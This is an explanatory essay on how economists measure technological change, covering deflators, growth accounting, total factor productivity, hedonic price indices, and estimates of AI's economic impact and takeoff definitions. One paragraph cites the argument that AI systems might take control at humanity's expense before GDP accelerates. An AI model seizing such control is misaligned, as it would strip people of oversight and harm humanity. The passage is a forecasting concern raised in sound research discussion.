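# Measuring the rate of technological change well enough to forecast AI impact

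## What does a forecaster need a measure of technological change for?

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the quality-adjusted output of the US artificial intelligence (AI) sector grew about 24-fold in 2024 and again in 2025. US gross domestic product (GDP), the standard measure of a country's output, grew 2.8% and 2.1% in those years, according to official figures reported by Quartz.

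Both sets of numbers can be right because they measure different things. Korinek and McKelvey track the computing work that AI systems do and treat every improvement in those systems as extra output. GDP covers the whole economy, in which AI is still a small part, and the agencies that compile it adjust for quality much more cautiously.

Economists had methods for measuring technological change long before modern AI. They compare output with the labour and capital used to produce it, correct prices for improvements in quality, and estimate what buyers gain from products that did not exist before. People who forecast the effects of AI have adopted these methods, along with their errors. How much an error matters depends on which quantity the forecaster is estimating and what the forecast is for.

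### Capability, potential, measured output and welfare

"Technological progress" can refer to at least four quantities. *Capability* is what a technology can do, such as the share of questions an AI model answers correctly on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). *Productive potential* is what the economy could produce if everyone who would profit from using the technology used it. *Measured output* is what statistical agencies record. *Welfare* is how well off people are.

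Machine translation shows how much these can differ. If a new model translates technical manuals as well as a professional does, capability jumps on the day of release. Productive potential rises by less, because an exporter still needs somebody to check the manual, and needs dealers abroad before the manual is useful. Measured output may hardly change. GDP includes only final goods and services, not those that other firms use up in production, so a translation that a manufacturer buys enters GDP only through the machine the manual comes with. A tourist who uses the same model to read menus for free is also better off, but there is no sale for a statistician to record.

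Measured output can rise before anyone uses the technology, though, because building a data centre adds to GDP as investment. Korinek and McKelvey observe that conventional statistics show this spending but almost none of AI's effects further downstream. A forecaster who saw GDP growth rise because of such construction could easily mistake spending on AI for the benefits of using it.

AI capability can also rise faster than welfare. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), a commentary on the Korinek and McKelvey estimates, gives the example that users may value speed and power a lot up to some point and much less beyond it. A 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted AI output therefore does not imply a 2,000% rise in value to users. Korinek and McKelvey accept this point. They base their quality adjustment on benchmark performance and describe the link between benchmarks and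 economic usefulness as uncertain.

The gap between what happens in the economy and what statistical agencies record may widen. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue in *Making AI Count* that current statistical frameworks would probably struggle to capture the full economic impact of generative AI, partly because official data poorly reflect changes in business processes and service quality. International accounting standards now list AI as a distinct asset, but valuing it remains a problem.

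### How a deflator creates real output

Nominal GDP is the value of the final goods and services produced in a period, at the prices of that period. Real GDP is the same value after removing price changes. To get from nominal to real, statisticians divide spending by a price index, which economists call a deflator:

1 + growth in real output = (1 + growth in spending) ÷ (1 + change in price)

In practice they do this separately for many categories of spending and then combine the results, but the division is the same at each step.

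Adjusting for price changes with a deflator can greatly alter how fast an economy appears to grow. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), reported that nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% and real GDP at 4.3%, which implies that prices rose at an annual rate of about 1.8% (1.062/1.043). For the same quarter, the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian economy grew 0.3% in the September quarter* (2026) reported that nominal GDP rose 2.1% in three months, the largest rise since mid-2022, while real GDP rose only 0.3%.

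So far the deflator has only removed inflation, but deflating is harder when the product itself improves. If this year's computer costs the same as last year's and is better, a buyer gets more for each dollar, and statisticians can treat the improvement as a fall in price. This is called quality adjustment, and it records a better product as more output. Statisticians have to judge the size of the fall because they can't observe a quality-adjusted price directly.

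Suppose spending on a product rises 10% in a year while its quality-adjusted price falls 20%. Real output then rises 37.5%, because 1.10 ÷ 0.80 = 1.375. If the statistician misses the price fall and records an unchanged price, measured real output rises only 10%. The price error removes more than two thirds of the growth from the statistics, even though spending was counted correctly.

The statistician can also make the opposite error. If they credit a 20% price fall for improvements that buyers do not care about, the accounts show 37.5% growth when the correct figure is 10%. Benchmark-based estimates of AI output raise this worry. In Korinek and McKelvey's data, spending on AI computing rose about 2.4-fold a year, so falling quality-adjusted prices account for the remaining factor of roughly ten in their 24-fold figure.

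People often estimate real growth by subtracting inflation from spending growth instead of dividing. The error is small for GDP as a whole, where 6.2% minus 1.8% gives 4.4%, close to the reported 4.3%. In the example above, subtraction gives 30% instead of the correct 37.5%, and it is useless when prices fall as fast as those of AI.

Any error in the deflator carries over into labour productivity, which is real output per hour worked. Forecasters often prefer productivity to GDP as a sign of technological change, because GDP also grows when more people work or people work longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the latest US figure, for the year to the third quarter of 2026. Hours are more or less counted, but real output is calculated by dividing nominal output by a deflator. If hours in the example stayed the same, productivity grew 37.5%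 or 10%, again depending only on the price index.

### Three uses of a measure

A forecaster uses measures of technological change to establish the past trend, to detect a break from it, and to define the event being forecast. An error that makes a measure useless for one of these purposes can be harmless for another.

Forecasts usually start from the past trend. The economist David Roodman, for example, fitted a model to long-run data on world output, and its median projection has output reaching infinity in 2047. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) converts this into a median date of 2037 for transformative AI, but warns against using such projections for that purpose, and Kokotajlo thinks Roodman would agree. Such forecasts depend on the size of past growth, and a steady error in measuring it accumulates. An economy that grows 3% a year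 for 30 years ends up 143% larger. If its statisticians understate growth by one percentage point every year, they will record it as only 81% larger. Anyone who uses that record to estimate how much growth a given amount of research produced will get too low an answer.

A steady measurement error does little harm when a forecaster is looking for a break from the trend. If true growth rises from 2% to 4% and statisticians miss one percentage point throughout, measured growth rises from 1% to 3%. Measured growth is too low in both periods, but the two-point acceleration is correct. An error that changes at the same time as the growth rate would distort the measured acceleration.

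| Case | True growth | Growth missed | Recorded growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant error | 2%, then 4% | 1 point, then 1 point | 1%, then 3% |
| Growing error | 2%, then 4% | 1 point, then 3 points | 1%, then 1% |
| Shrinking error | 2%, then 2% | 1 point, then none | 1%, then 2% |

A growing error hides a real acceleration, while a shrinking one, as can happen when an agency improves its methods, makes the data show an acceleration that never took place. Much of the dispute over how fast technology advanced in the computer age is therefore about whether errors in past data were steady or changing.

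An error in measured GDP growth can also increase as an industry's share of the economy rises, even if statistical methods get no worse. Suppose statisticians understate real growth in one industry by 20 percentage points a year. While that industry accounts for 1% of the economy, the error takes 0.2 points off GDP growth, which would probably go unnoticed. If its share reaches 10%, the same error takes off 2 points, about as much as US GDP grew in 2025. This is a risk with an industry whose products improve quickly and whose share of spending is rising.

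Noise is a separate problem, and it affects this use most. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) charts official figures for US economic growth, which rose from 0.1% at the start of 2025 to 4% in the next quarter, fell to 0.2% at the end of the year, and reached 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. These are annual rates, which show what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a year, so they exaggerate the effect of short-lived events. Technological progress did not stop and restart with these swings. The Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that a federal government shutdown alone took about one percentage point off growth in the last quarter of 2025.

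The Bureau of Economic Analysis also revises its figures after publication. Its *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) puts growth for that last quarter of 2025 at 0.5%, down from earlier estimates of 1.4% and 0.7%. By November 2026 the estimate was 0.2%. The Bureau's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates* describes a September update that reopened every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026. Some of the price data were missing too. The shutdown prevented the collection of consumer prices for October 2025, so the Bureau used an average of September and November.

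Gross domestic income (GDI) gives a rough check on the size of this problem. It adds up what people and firms earn from production, and in principle it equals GDP because everything spent on output is income to someone. In the April release, real GDI grew 2.6% in the last quarter of 2025, while real GDP grew 0.5%. The two rates were much closer over the full year, at 2.4% and 2.1%. A single quarter of growth is therefore very weak evidence about technology, and a forecaster looking for a break in the trend has to weigh spotting it early against the risk of a false alarm.

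**The event being forecast.** Many AI forecasts concern a takeoff, a period in which AI progress, or growth caused by AI, speeds up sharply. AI progress and economic growth need not speed up together, so a forecast of takeoff means little until its author says which is meant. Authors have drawn on different quantities to do so:

- Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, uses measured output. In Kokotajlo's summary, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before the first time it doubles in one.
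- Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI timelines, uses productive potential. Kokotajlo quotes her description of transformative AI as software that causes a tenfold acceleration in world economic growth, "assuming that it is used everywhere that it would be economically profitable".
- Tom Davidson uses capability. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* his main metric is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022, and AI that could readily automate all of them.
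- The book *Superintelligence* also uses capability but starts the clock later. As Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, explains, it measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence.

Christiano's definition is robust to modest errors. An economy has to grow about 19% a year on average to double in four years, while at 3% a year doubling takes about 23 years. If statisticians missed one percentage point of growth every year, the doubling would appear in the record less than three months late. Cotra's definition is more fragile because it depends on the ratio of two growth rates, which a constant error distorts even though it leaves the difference between them unchanged. Suppose true growth starts at 3% but is recorded as 2%. When true growth reaches 21%, recorded growth will be 20%, so a sevenfold acceleration will be recorded as tenfold.

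Kokotajlo objects more fundamentally to all such uses of GDP, which he considers overrated as a metric for both the timing and the speed of AI progress. He argues that an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control at humanity's expense, might happen before GDP accelerates. If it did, even forecasters with perfect GDP data would see the acceleration only after the event they most want warning of. This seems a good reason not to define takeoff by output alone, but a weaker reason to ignore output, which remains the most direct evidence on whether AI is changing the economy.

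Defining takeoff by capability avoids the need for a deflator but creates other measurement problems. Davidson's best guess is that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times more effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) than training AI able to do 20% of them. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, closing that gap would take four years, or less if AI sped up the growth. The accuracy of such a forecast depends on how well we can measure algorithmic efficiency and tell when AI "could readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks, which no statistical agency tracks.

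## How do economists calculate the rate of technological progress?

Labour productivity rises when technology improves, but it also rises when firms give each worker more equipment. A builder with an excavator moves more earth per hour than a builder with a shovel, even if excavators have not changed in decades. To isolate technology, economists use growth accounting, which subtracts the contributions of capital and labour from output growth. The remainder is total factor productivity (TFP) growth.

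### Deriving the residual

Robert Solow set out the standard derivation in a 1957 article. *Productivity and Economic Growth*, a history of the field, credits the article with uniting the theory of production, statistical methods and the new national accounts. Solow assumed that output (Y) depends on capital (K), labour (L) and the level of technology (A):

Y = A × F(K, L)

F describes how capital and labour combine, and A multiplies whatever they produce. For small changes it follows that

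growth of Y = growth of A + (a × growth of K) + (b × growth of L)

where *a* is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises 1%, and *b* is the same for labour. Nobody can observe *a* and *b* directly, so Solow inferred them from incomes. In a competitive market, firms hire until the last hour of work adds as much revenue as it costs, so the wage equals the value of what an extra hour produces. Total wages divided by the value of output then equal *b*, and capital's share of income equals *a* for the same reason. If doubling both inputs exactly doubles output (constant returns to scale), the two shares add up to one, and

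TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose output grows 3.0% in a year, capital 4.0% and hours worked 1.0%, and capital receives 35% of income. Capital accounts for 1.4 percentage points of the growth (0.35 × 4.0) and labour for 0.65 (0.65 × 1.0), which leaves TFP growth of 0.95%. Economists call this the residual because they get it by subtraction. Solow attributed about seven eighths of the rise in US output per hour between 1909 and 1949 to technical change, although nobody had measured technical change directly.

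### Measuring the inputs better

Any growth in inputs that the statistician misses ends up in the residual. In the example, labour input grew 1.0% because hours worked grew 1.0%. If workers also became more skilled, so that an average hour was worth 0.3% more than the year before, labour input grew 1.3%. The extra 0.3 percentage points account for about 0.2 percentage points of output growth (0.65 × 0.3), and the residual falls from 0.95% to about 0.75%.

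In 1967, Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches took this reasoning to its limit and hypothesized that hardly any TFP growth would remain if economists measured output and inputs accurately. One of their main corrections was to measure capital by the service that buildings and machines provide each year, which is what matters for production. Earlier work had used the total value of these assets. If owners need a 5% annual return, a building that loses 2% of its value a year has to earn 7 cents a year for every dollar invested in it, while a server that loses 30% has to earn 35 cents. A dollar of servers therefore supplies about five times the annual service of a dollar of buildings, so a firm that shifts its investment towards servers increases its capital input even if the total value of its assets stays the same.

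Both corrections are now part of the official US statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics weights 90 types of asset by estimated rental prices, and weights the hours of workers of different age, education and sex by their share of total wages (*Total Factor Productivity*, 2026). Shifts in the make-up of the workforce raised labour input by 0.5% a year between 1987 and 2025. TFP grew 0.9% a year after adjusting for these shifts, and would appear to have grown about 0.3 percentage points faster without the adjustment. Better measurement of inputs has therefore shrunk the residual but not eliminated it.

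### What else the residual contains

Technology is only one of the things left over, and the Bureau also lists efficiency improvements, returns to scale, the reallocation of resources and "other factors".

Solow's formula assumes constant returns to scale, so it overstates technical progress when returns are increasing. In the example, capital and labour together accounted for 2.05 points of growth. If 1% more of both inputs yields 1.1% more output, they account for about 2.25 points, and about 0.2 points of the growth credited to technical progress came from the economy getting bigger.

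A firm with market power, meaning it can charge well above its costs, pays workers less than the value of what their last hour adds, so labour's share of income understates *b*. When hours jump in a boom, part of what the extra work produced then looks like better technology. *Invariance Properties of Solow's Productivity Residual* tests Solow's assumptions by checking whether the residual changes with demand. If the assumptions hold, it should not, because demand for a product has nothing to do with how well firms can make it. The residual does change with demand in a great many industries, and the paper concludes that increasing returns and market power are the leading cause.

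Changes in misallocation also affect measured TFP, even without any change in size or pricing. If workers move from a badly run firm to a well-run one, the economy produces more with the same capital and labour, so measured TFP rises although nobody has invented anything. The residual also includes the effects of capital that statisticians don't count, such as firms' investment in reorganising their work.

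Errors in deflators distort measured TFP, as they do labour productivity. Errors in equipment prices have two opposing effects, because equipment is one firm's output and another's input. If statisticians miss a fall in server prices, they understate the production of servers, which lowers measured TFP, but they also understate the growth of capital in the firms that use servers, which raises measured TFP.

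### Correcting for idle capacity

Over short periods, the largest distortion comes from firms not fully using their capacity. FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, a page in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, lists official TFP growth of 3.9% in 2021, −1.1% in 2022 and 1.6% in 2023. American firms are unlikely to have known less about production in 2022 than in 2021. A machine counts as capital whether or not it is running, and an hour of work counts the same whether the worker is rushed or waiting for orders, so output can rise and fall much more than measured inputs do.

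Statisticians cannot observe how hard people work, but Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball inferred it in a 2006 article. A firm with more orders than it can easily fill will lengthen its employees' hours, run its machines for longer and ask people to work harder at the same time. They therefore used changes in hours per worker, which are recorded, to estimate changes in effort and machine use. They also corrected for returns to scale, market power and shifts of resources between industries. After these corrections, they found that when technology improved, firms at first used far fewer inputs and output changed little. Output rose strongly only after several years. If AI follows the same pattern, forecasters who look only for a jump in output will notice the improvement in technology late.

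*A quarterly, utilization-adjusted series on total factor productivity* (Fernald, 2012) applied the method to quarterly data for the US business sector. The correction can be large. In the latest figures from the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, TFP over the four quarters to mid-2026 rose 1.1% before the adjustment and fell 0.4% after it, because firms appear to have worked their existing staff and equipment harder. The fall is probably not evidence that technology got worse, because the adjustment is itself an estimate and the quarterly series omits the corrections for imperfect competition and reallocation, for which the data are too limited.

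### The same calculation from prices

Economists can also calculate TFP growth without measuring quantities at all. If the value of output equals the income of capital and labour, any growth in one must match growth in the other, and rearranging the terms gives

TFP growth = (capital's share × growth in the rental price of capital) + (labour's share × wage growth) − growth in output prices

TFP growth appears here as output prices rising more slowly than input prices. Suppose that in the earlier example wages rose 4% and the rental price of capital rose 1%. Input prices then rose 2.95% on average (0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 4). If output prices rose 2.0%, TFP growth is the difference, 0.95%, the same as before.

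This version is useful where prices are easier to observe than output, as they often are for AI services. It also shows why a fall in the price of AI can reflect progress by suppliers as well as by AI developers. If the price of a given service falls 30% in a year while the chips and other inputs used to provide it get 10% cheaper, roughly 20 points of the fall reflect the developer's own productivity and the rest comes from its suppliers. This calculation holds only if the developer's profit margin is steady. A developer that starts selling at a loss to win customers will appear to have become more productive.

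The price version required no production function, only the fact that someone receives every dollar of output as income. Critics including Herbert Simon and Paul Samuelson pointed out identities of this kind in 1979. The accounts will always produce a residual, however badly Solow's assumptions describe the economy, so obtaining one is not evidence that it measures technology. Whether it does depends on how close the economy is to competition and constant returns.

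### From one industry to the whole economy

Forecasts of AI's effects usually start from an improvement in one industry or one kind of work, and need a way to scale it up. The standard tool is a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In the notation of Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*,

growth of aggregate TFP = sum over producers of (λ × growth of the producer's TFP)

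where λ is the producer's sales divided by GDP. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives the example of a technology that accounts for a fifth of spending. If its productivity falls 10%, total output falls by a fiftieth, or 2%, once the economy has fully adjusted.

The weights add up to more than one because they use sales, which include sales to other firms. In an economy where a miller sells $60 of flour to a baker, who sells $100 of bread, GDP is $100 but total sales are $160. If both become 1% more productive, output rises 1.6%, because the baker makes more bread from each bag of flour and each bag takes less work to produce.

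Hulten's theorem assumes an efficient economy and is exact only for small changes. Baqaee and Farhi point out that Walmart and US electricity production each had sales of roughly 4% of GDP, so the theorem implies that equal setbacks to the two would do equal damage. Most people would expect losing much of the electricity supply to be far worse, and their results support this, because shoppers can go to other stores but most firms cannot produce without power. As electricity became scarce, its price would soar and its share of spending would rise, so a weight of 4% would soon be too small.

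Large improvements raise the same problem. Suppose a product that accounts for 10% of spending becomes ten times cheaper to make. The gain in GDP depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which buyers increase their use of the product, relative to other things, when its relative price falls 1%. In a simple economy that makes everything from labour, the results are:

| Response of buyers | Elasticity | Gain in GDP |
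|---|---|---|
| Use the product in fixed proportion to everything else | 0 | 10% |
| Keep spending 10% of their income on it | 1 | 26% |
| Spend a growing share of their income on it | 2 | 90% |

The starting weight is 10% in every row, so a forecaster cannot tell from the industry's current size which row applies. Baqaee and Farhi argue that different sectors mostly complement one another, which puts them nearer the top row and makes large gains in one sector worth less than Hulten's theorem suggests. Firms within a sector can replace each other more easily, so large gains at one firm are worth more than the theorem suggests.

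### Acemoglu's small estimate for AI

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied a version of the theorem to tasks instead of industries. If AI affects the economy by making existing tasks cheaper, the gain in TFP is the share of the economy that those tasks represent multiplied by the average saving on them. The main estimate multiplies four numbers:

- AI can affect 19.9% of tasks.
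- It will be profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years.
- AI saves 27% of labour costs on such tasks, an average from early studies of call centres and writing.
- Labour makes up 57% of the cost of the tasks.

The product is about 0.7%. Acemoglu then reduced the estimate to below 0.55%, because the early studies covered tasks with clear measures of success and he expected AI to save less on harder ones. Both figures are totals for a decade, as Marginal Revolution's post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) stressed. The post considered a gain ten times as large plausible. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu still estimated roughly 0.55% in June 2026 and thought that huge gains would need something close to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly everything people can.

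The formula is simple, so most of the disagreement is about its inputs. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) ran an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with or without one of 13 AI models. Those with AI earned 81% more per minute at a fixed rate per task, and each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8%. Merali projected that trend five years ahead and got a productivity gain of 175%. Multiplying this by Acemoglu's figures of 19.9% and 57% gave a gain of about 20% for the whole economy.

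Merali's estimate is about 28 times as large as Acemoglu's 0.7%. Merali measures newer models, which accounts for a factor of three, and assumes they will keep improving, which accounts for a factor of about two. The largest factor, more than four, comes from dropping Acemoglu's assumption that only 23% of the affected tasks are worth automating. As Merali argues, running a model costs very little compared with a professional's wage, but firms also have to pay for integrating it and checking its work.

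A 175% gain is also too large for simple multiplication. Merali's inputs imply a gain for the economy of about 12% if spending shares stay constant, and about 8% if firms need all tasks in fixed proportions. The experiment found no statistically significant benefit on tasks that required several steps with outside tools, but participants had only a chat window with limited access to tools, so it may understate what current AI can do on such work.

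Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated time savings from 100,000 real conversations with Claude. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI, and the average saving was about 80%. Using Hulten's theorem, Anthropic calculated that if the whole economy adopted the existing models over ten years, labour productivity growth would rise by 1.8 percentage points a year over that decade, and TFP growth by 1.1 points. (Labour productivity rises more because firms invest more when TFP rises.) The analysis did not count the time people spend checking Claude's answers outside the conversation. In January 2026 Anthropic accounted for tasks at which Claude fails and revised its estimate to about 1.0 to 1.2 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

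All three estimates count only savings on tasks that people already do. They exclude, for example, a medicine that nobody could have developed without AI, and any speed-up in research itself. Merali mentions research as a reason why even 20% may be too low. Acemoglu's result is best read as an estimate of what AI would add if it only made some existing work moderately cheaper, so it is of little use for assessing the scenarios that takeoff forecasters have in mind.

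### The US record

The official figures for private business outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, give the baseline for judging an acceleration:

| Period | TFP growth per year | Labour productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| 2000–2007 | 1.3% | 2.7% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 2019–2025 | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| 1987–2025 | 0.9% | 2.0% |

The table's shorter periods follow business cycles, which limits the distortion from idle capacity but can hide changes within a cycle. The San Francisco Fed's *SF FedViews* (2026) uses different periods and finds that labour productivity in the business sector grew 3.3% a year from 1996 to 2004, 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 2.5% more recently. These figures show the late-1990s boom much more clearly than the table, which averages it with the slower early 1990s.

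Labour productivity has recently grown more than twice as fast as TFP. Of the 2.2% growth in labour productivity in 2025, the Bureau attributes 0.9 points to more capital per hour, 0.4 to the make-up of the workforce and 0.8 to TFP (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding). The difference matters for AI because firms that fill data centres with servers raise labour productivity by adding capital per hour, even if the servers have not yet made anyone else more productive. The 2025 estimate is also preliminary. The Bureau has data for only six broad types of asset instead of 90, so it cannot yet account for a shift within equipment towards servers.

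Acemoglu's estimated gain of 0.55% over a decade would raise annual TFP growth from a baseline of 0.9% to about 0.96%. Nobody could detect an increase that small, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revised total factor productivity 2024* (2025) changed the growth rate for a single year by 0.2 points, more than three times as much. Anthropic's lower estimate would add about 0.6 or 0.7 points and take TFP growth to at least 1.5%, and Merali's would take it to about 2.7%. Either rate, sustained for a decade, would exceed the rate for every period in the table.

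## How do statisticians separate better quality from higher prices?

Growth accounting takes the deflator as given, but a deflator is accurate only if it compares products of equal quality, which is hard because products keep changing. According to an estimate in the National Academies' *At What Price?* (2002), data collectors for the US consumer price index (CPI) had to replace about 4% of the items they priced each month in 1995, or about 30% over the year, because the original was no longer on the shelf. Each time, someone had to judge how much of the price difference between the old and new items was due to quality.

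### Following the same product

The simplest solution is never to compare different products. A matched-model index includes only products on sale in both periods. The statistician records the prices of a sample of products, prices exactly the same products again in the next period, divides each new price by the old one, and averages the ratios using shares of spending as weights:

price index = sum over matched products of (share of spending × new price ÷ old price)

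Such a comparison holds quality constant but leaves out products that have just arrived or disappeared. The method therefore assumes that old models fall in price when better ones arrive. Competition can cause this. If a better model goes on sale at the same price, sellers of the old one have to cut its price or lose customers, and that cut lowers the index.

Suppose lamp A costs 10, and then lamp B enters the market at 10 and gives twice the light. If the price of A drops to 5, the matched index correctly falls by half. If A stays at 10, the index doesn't change, even though anyone who buys B now gets light at half the old price. The fall won't appear in the next period either, because B, which now counts as a matched product, still costs 10.

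Eventually A disappears and B may replace it in the sample. *Quality Adjustment at Scale* (Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) describes the options that analysts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics then have. If they call the two lamps comparable, they compare 10 with 10 and record no change. If they call them non-comparable, they can "link out" any price difference, which means treating all of it as quality, and again no fall enters the index. Only an explicit adjustment for the extra light would record the 50% fall. The Bureau also replaces items on a schedule, after at most four years, and then it always links out the difference.

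### Using the differences between products

A hedonic index estimates what quality is worth by comparing products that differ in quality. In its simplest form the statistician pools prices from two periods and fits the regression

ln(price) = a + b × ln(quality) + d × T + error

where T is 0 in the first period and 1 in the second. Here *b* is roughly the percentage by which price rises when quality is 1% higher, and *d* measures how much prices changed for a product of given quality. With several characteristics, such as a computer's memory and speed, each gets its own term. This is the time-dummy version, named after the variable T.

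Lamps A and B alone would not be enough to estimate it. They sell at the same price in the second period, so the regression would put the value of extra light at zero. It needs a market in which brighter lamps usually cost more, such as this one:

| Lamp | Light | Price in period 1 | Price in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 2 | not on sale | 10 |
| D | 1 | not on sale | 5 |

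If the statistician uses only newly launched lamps in the second period, B and D, the regression gives *b* = 1 and *d* = −0.69, which is a 50% fall in price. If A and C stay in the second-period sample with equal weight, *d* is −0.35 and the fall is only 29%. The 50% estimate is better because hardly anyone would still buy A or C at those prices, but a statistician who has list prices and no sales figures cannot tell that those lamps have stopped selling.

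The imputation version runs a separate regression for each period and uses it to estimate what a product would have cost when it wasn't on sale. The period 1 regression estimates that a lamp as bright as B would have cost 20. B costs 10 in period 2, so its price fell 50%. Ehrlich and colleagues calculate one index for everything people bought in the first period, including products that later disappeared, and another for everything they bought in the second, including new products, then average the two. Running separate regressions lets the value of each characteristic change over time, which the time-dummy version doesn't allow, but it requires enough data for a reliable regression in every period.

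### What a hedonic index can say about welfare

Hedonic models estimate how a product's price varies with its characteristics. Sherwin Rosen showed in 1974 that this relation comes from buyers with different tastes meeting sellers with different costs. Its slope at a given product measures what the people who chose that product would pay for slightly more quality. Other buyers may value the improvement differently, and even the same buyers might pay much less per unit for a large one. Economic theory therefore supports a weaker claim than the Bureau of Labor Statistics makes when it says its hedonic models determine "the value of the utility derived from each of the characteristics" of a product.

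Ariel Pakes argued in 2003 that the coefficients generally do not measure buyers' valuations. If sellers have market power, the coefficients also reflect profit margins and shift whenever a new competitor or a better product arrives. Pakes therefore wanted statisticians to re-estimate them every period.

Pakes showed that a hedonic index can set a limit on changes in the cost of living, even if nobody can interpret its coefficients. If your income rises enough to buy everything you bought last year at this year's prices, you are at least as well off as before, and you may do better by switching to something new. An index based on last year's purchases, with imputed prices for discontinued products, therefore gives an upper bound on the rise in the cost of living. By the same reasoning, an index based on this year's purchases gives a lower bound. Ehrlich and colleagues caution that the argument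 assumes statisticians know the true relation between price and characteristics, when in practice they have to estimate it from incomplete descriptions. A wholly new characteristic is also a problem, because earlier prices contain no information about its value.

### When Intel stopped cutting the price of old chips

Microprocessors, the main chips in computers, are a real example of lamp A. In the early 2000s Intel, the dominant maker, lowered its list prices for existing chips as it brought out better ones. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) found that every desktop chip Intel launched in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year. The share fell to about 60% for chips launched between 2004 and 2009, and to about 20% for those launched between 2010 and 2012.

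The official producer price index (PPI), which tracks the prices that producers charge, used matched models throughout. Byrne and colleagues compared it with hedonic indices that they built from Intel's price lists:

| Average change in microprocessor prices per year | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official PPI | −48% | −26% | −6% |
| Hedonic, test performance, prices from a chip's first year | −42% | −46% | −42% |
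| Hedonic, test performance, all prices | −40% | −42% | −27% |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics, prices from a chip's first year | −41% | −18% | −14% |

Newly launched chips kept getting faster while their average list price fell 11% a year, so the price of a chip of constant quality must have fallen by more than 11% a year. Yet the PPI made it look as if the chip industry's progress had nearly stopped.

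Byrne and colleagues prefer the index that uses only a chip's first four quarters on sale, because a chip's list price is misleading after that. Either Intel held the prices of old chips steady, in which case presumably few people bought them, or it gave large customers discounts that do not appear in its price lists. Nobody outside Intel knows which. Kenneth Flamm, another economist who studies chip prices, doubts the discount explanation because he found no break after 2006 in the relation between Intel's list prices and retail prices. Byrne and colleagues reply that retail prices are not evidence about deals with large computer makers.

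The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on the definition of quality. Until about 2004, chips got faster mainly through higher clock speed, the number of basic steps per second. When heat became a problem, clock speeds levelled off and Intel improved its chips in other ways, such as by putting several processors on each one. A regression on clock speed and other technical features shows little improvement after that, although scores on a standard set of computing tasks kept rising by about 29% a year. Byrne and colleagues are surely right to prefer the scores, since people buy a chip for what it does. Anyone who builds a price index for AI services has to make a similar choice between technical features and performance on tasks.

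The 6% figure is far too low, but their figure of 42% is less certain. For a buyer who cared only about computing per dollar, an 11% fall in launch prices and a 29% rise in performance amount to a price fall of about 31% a year (0.89 ÷ 1.29), still far more than 6%. The hedonic index falls faster largely because, in the regressions for 2006 to 2013, a chip that was 1% faster sold for between 2% and 3% more. Buyers may have got that much more use out of it, or Intel may just have charged its keenest customers a high margin, which is Pakes's worry about reading coefficients as valuations.

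The mistake had little effect on GDP, because most chips are not final goods. But it mattered to people who used chip prices to judge how fast the technology was advancing.

### Two centuries of light

Errors of this kind can grow enormous over a long period. In the 1990s the economist William Nordhaus estimated the price of light from prehistory to 1992. He tracked the price of light itself rather than the price of candles or bulbs, using the lumen-hour as his unit. A candle gives off 13 lumens while it burns, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, which describes his experiments with wood fires and oil lamps. The price of a lumen-hour depends on the cost of the fuel, the cost of the equipment, and how efficiently the equipment turns fuel into light. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* describes the same calculation for a separate series.

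Lighting efficiency changed most. HumanProgress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* lists Nordhaus's figures in lumens per watt: about 0.1 for a whale-wax candle, 0.25 for early town gas, 2.6 for an electric bulb in 1883, 14 for the same kind of bulb in 1990, and 68 for a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992.

Nordhaus also expressed the price of light in hours of work, which avoids the need for a general price index. In the Paleolithic, people had to work 58 hours, mostly gathering wood, for 1,000 lumen-hours of light, about what an ordinary 60-watt bulb gives in 70 minutes. The same amount took about 5 hours of work in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992. *The Price of Nails since 1700* (Sichel 2017) reports that light became about 3,400 times cheaper relative to other consumer prices between 1800 and 1992. That works out to a fall of about 4% a year.

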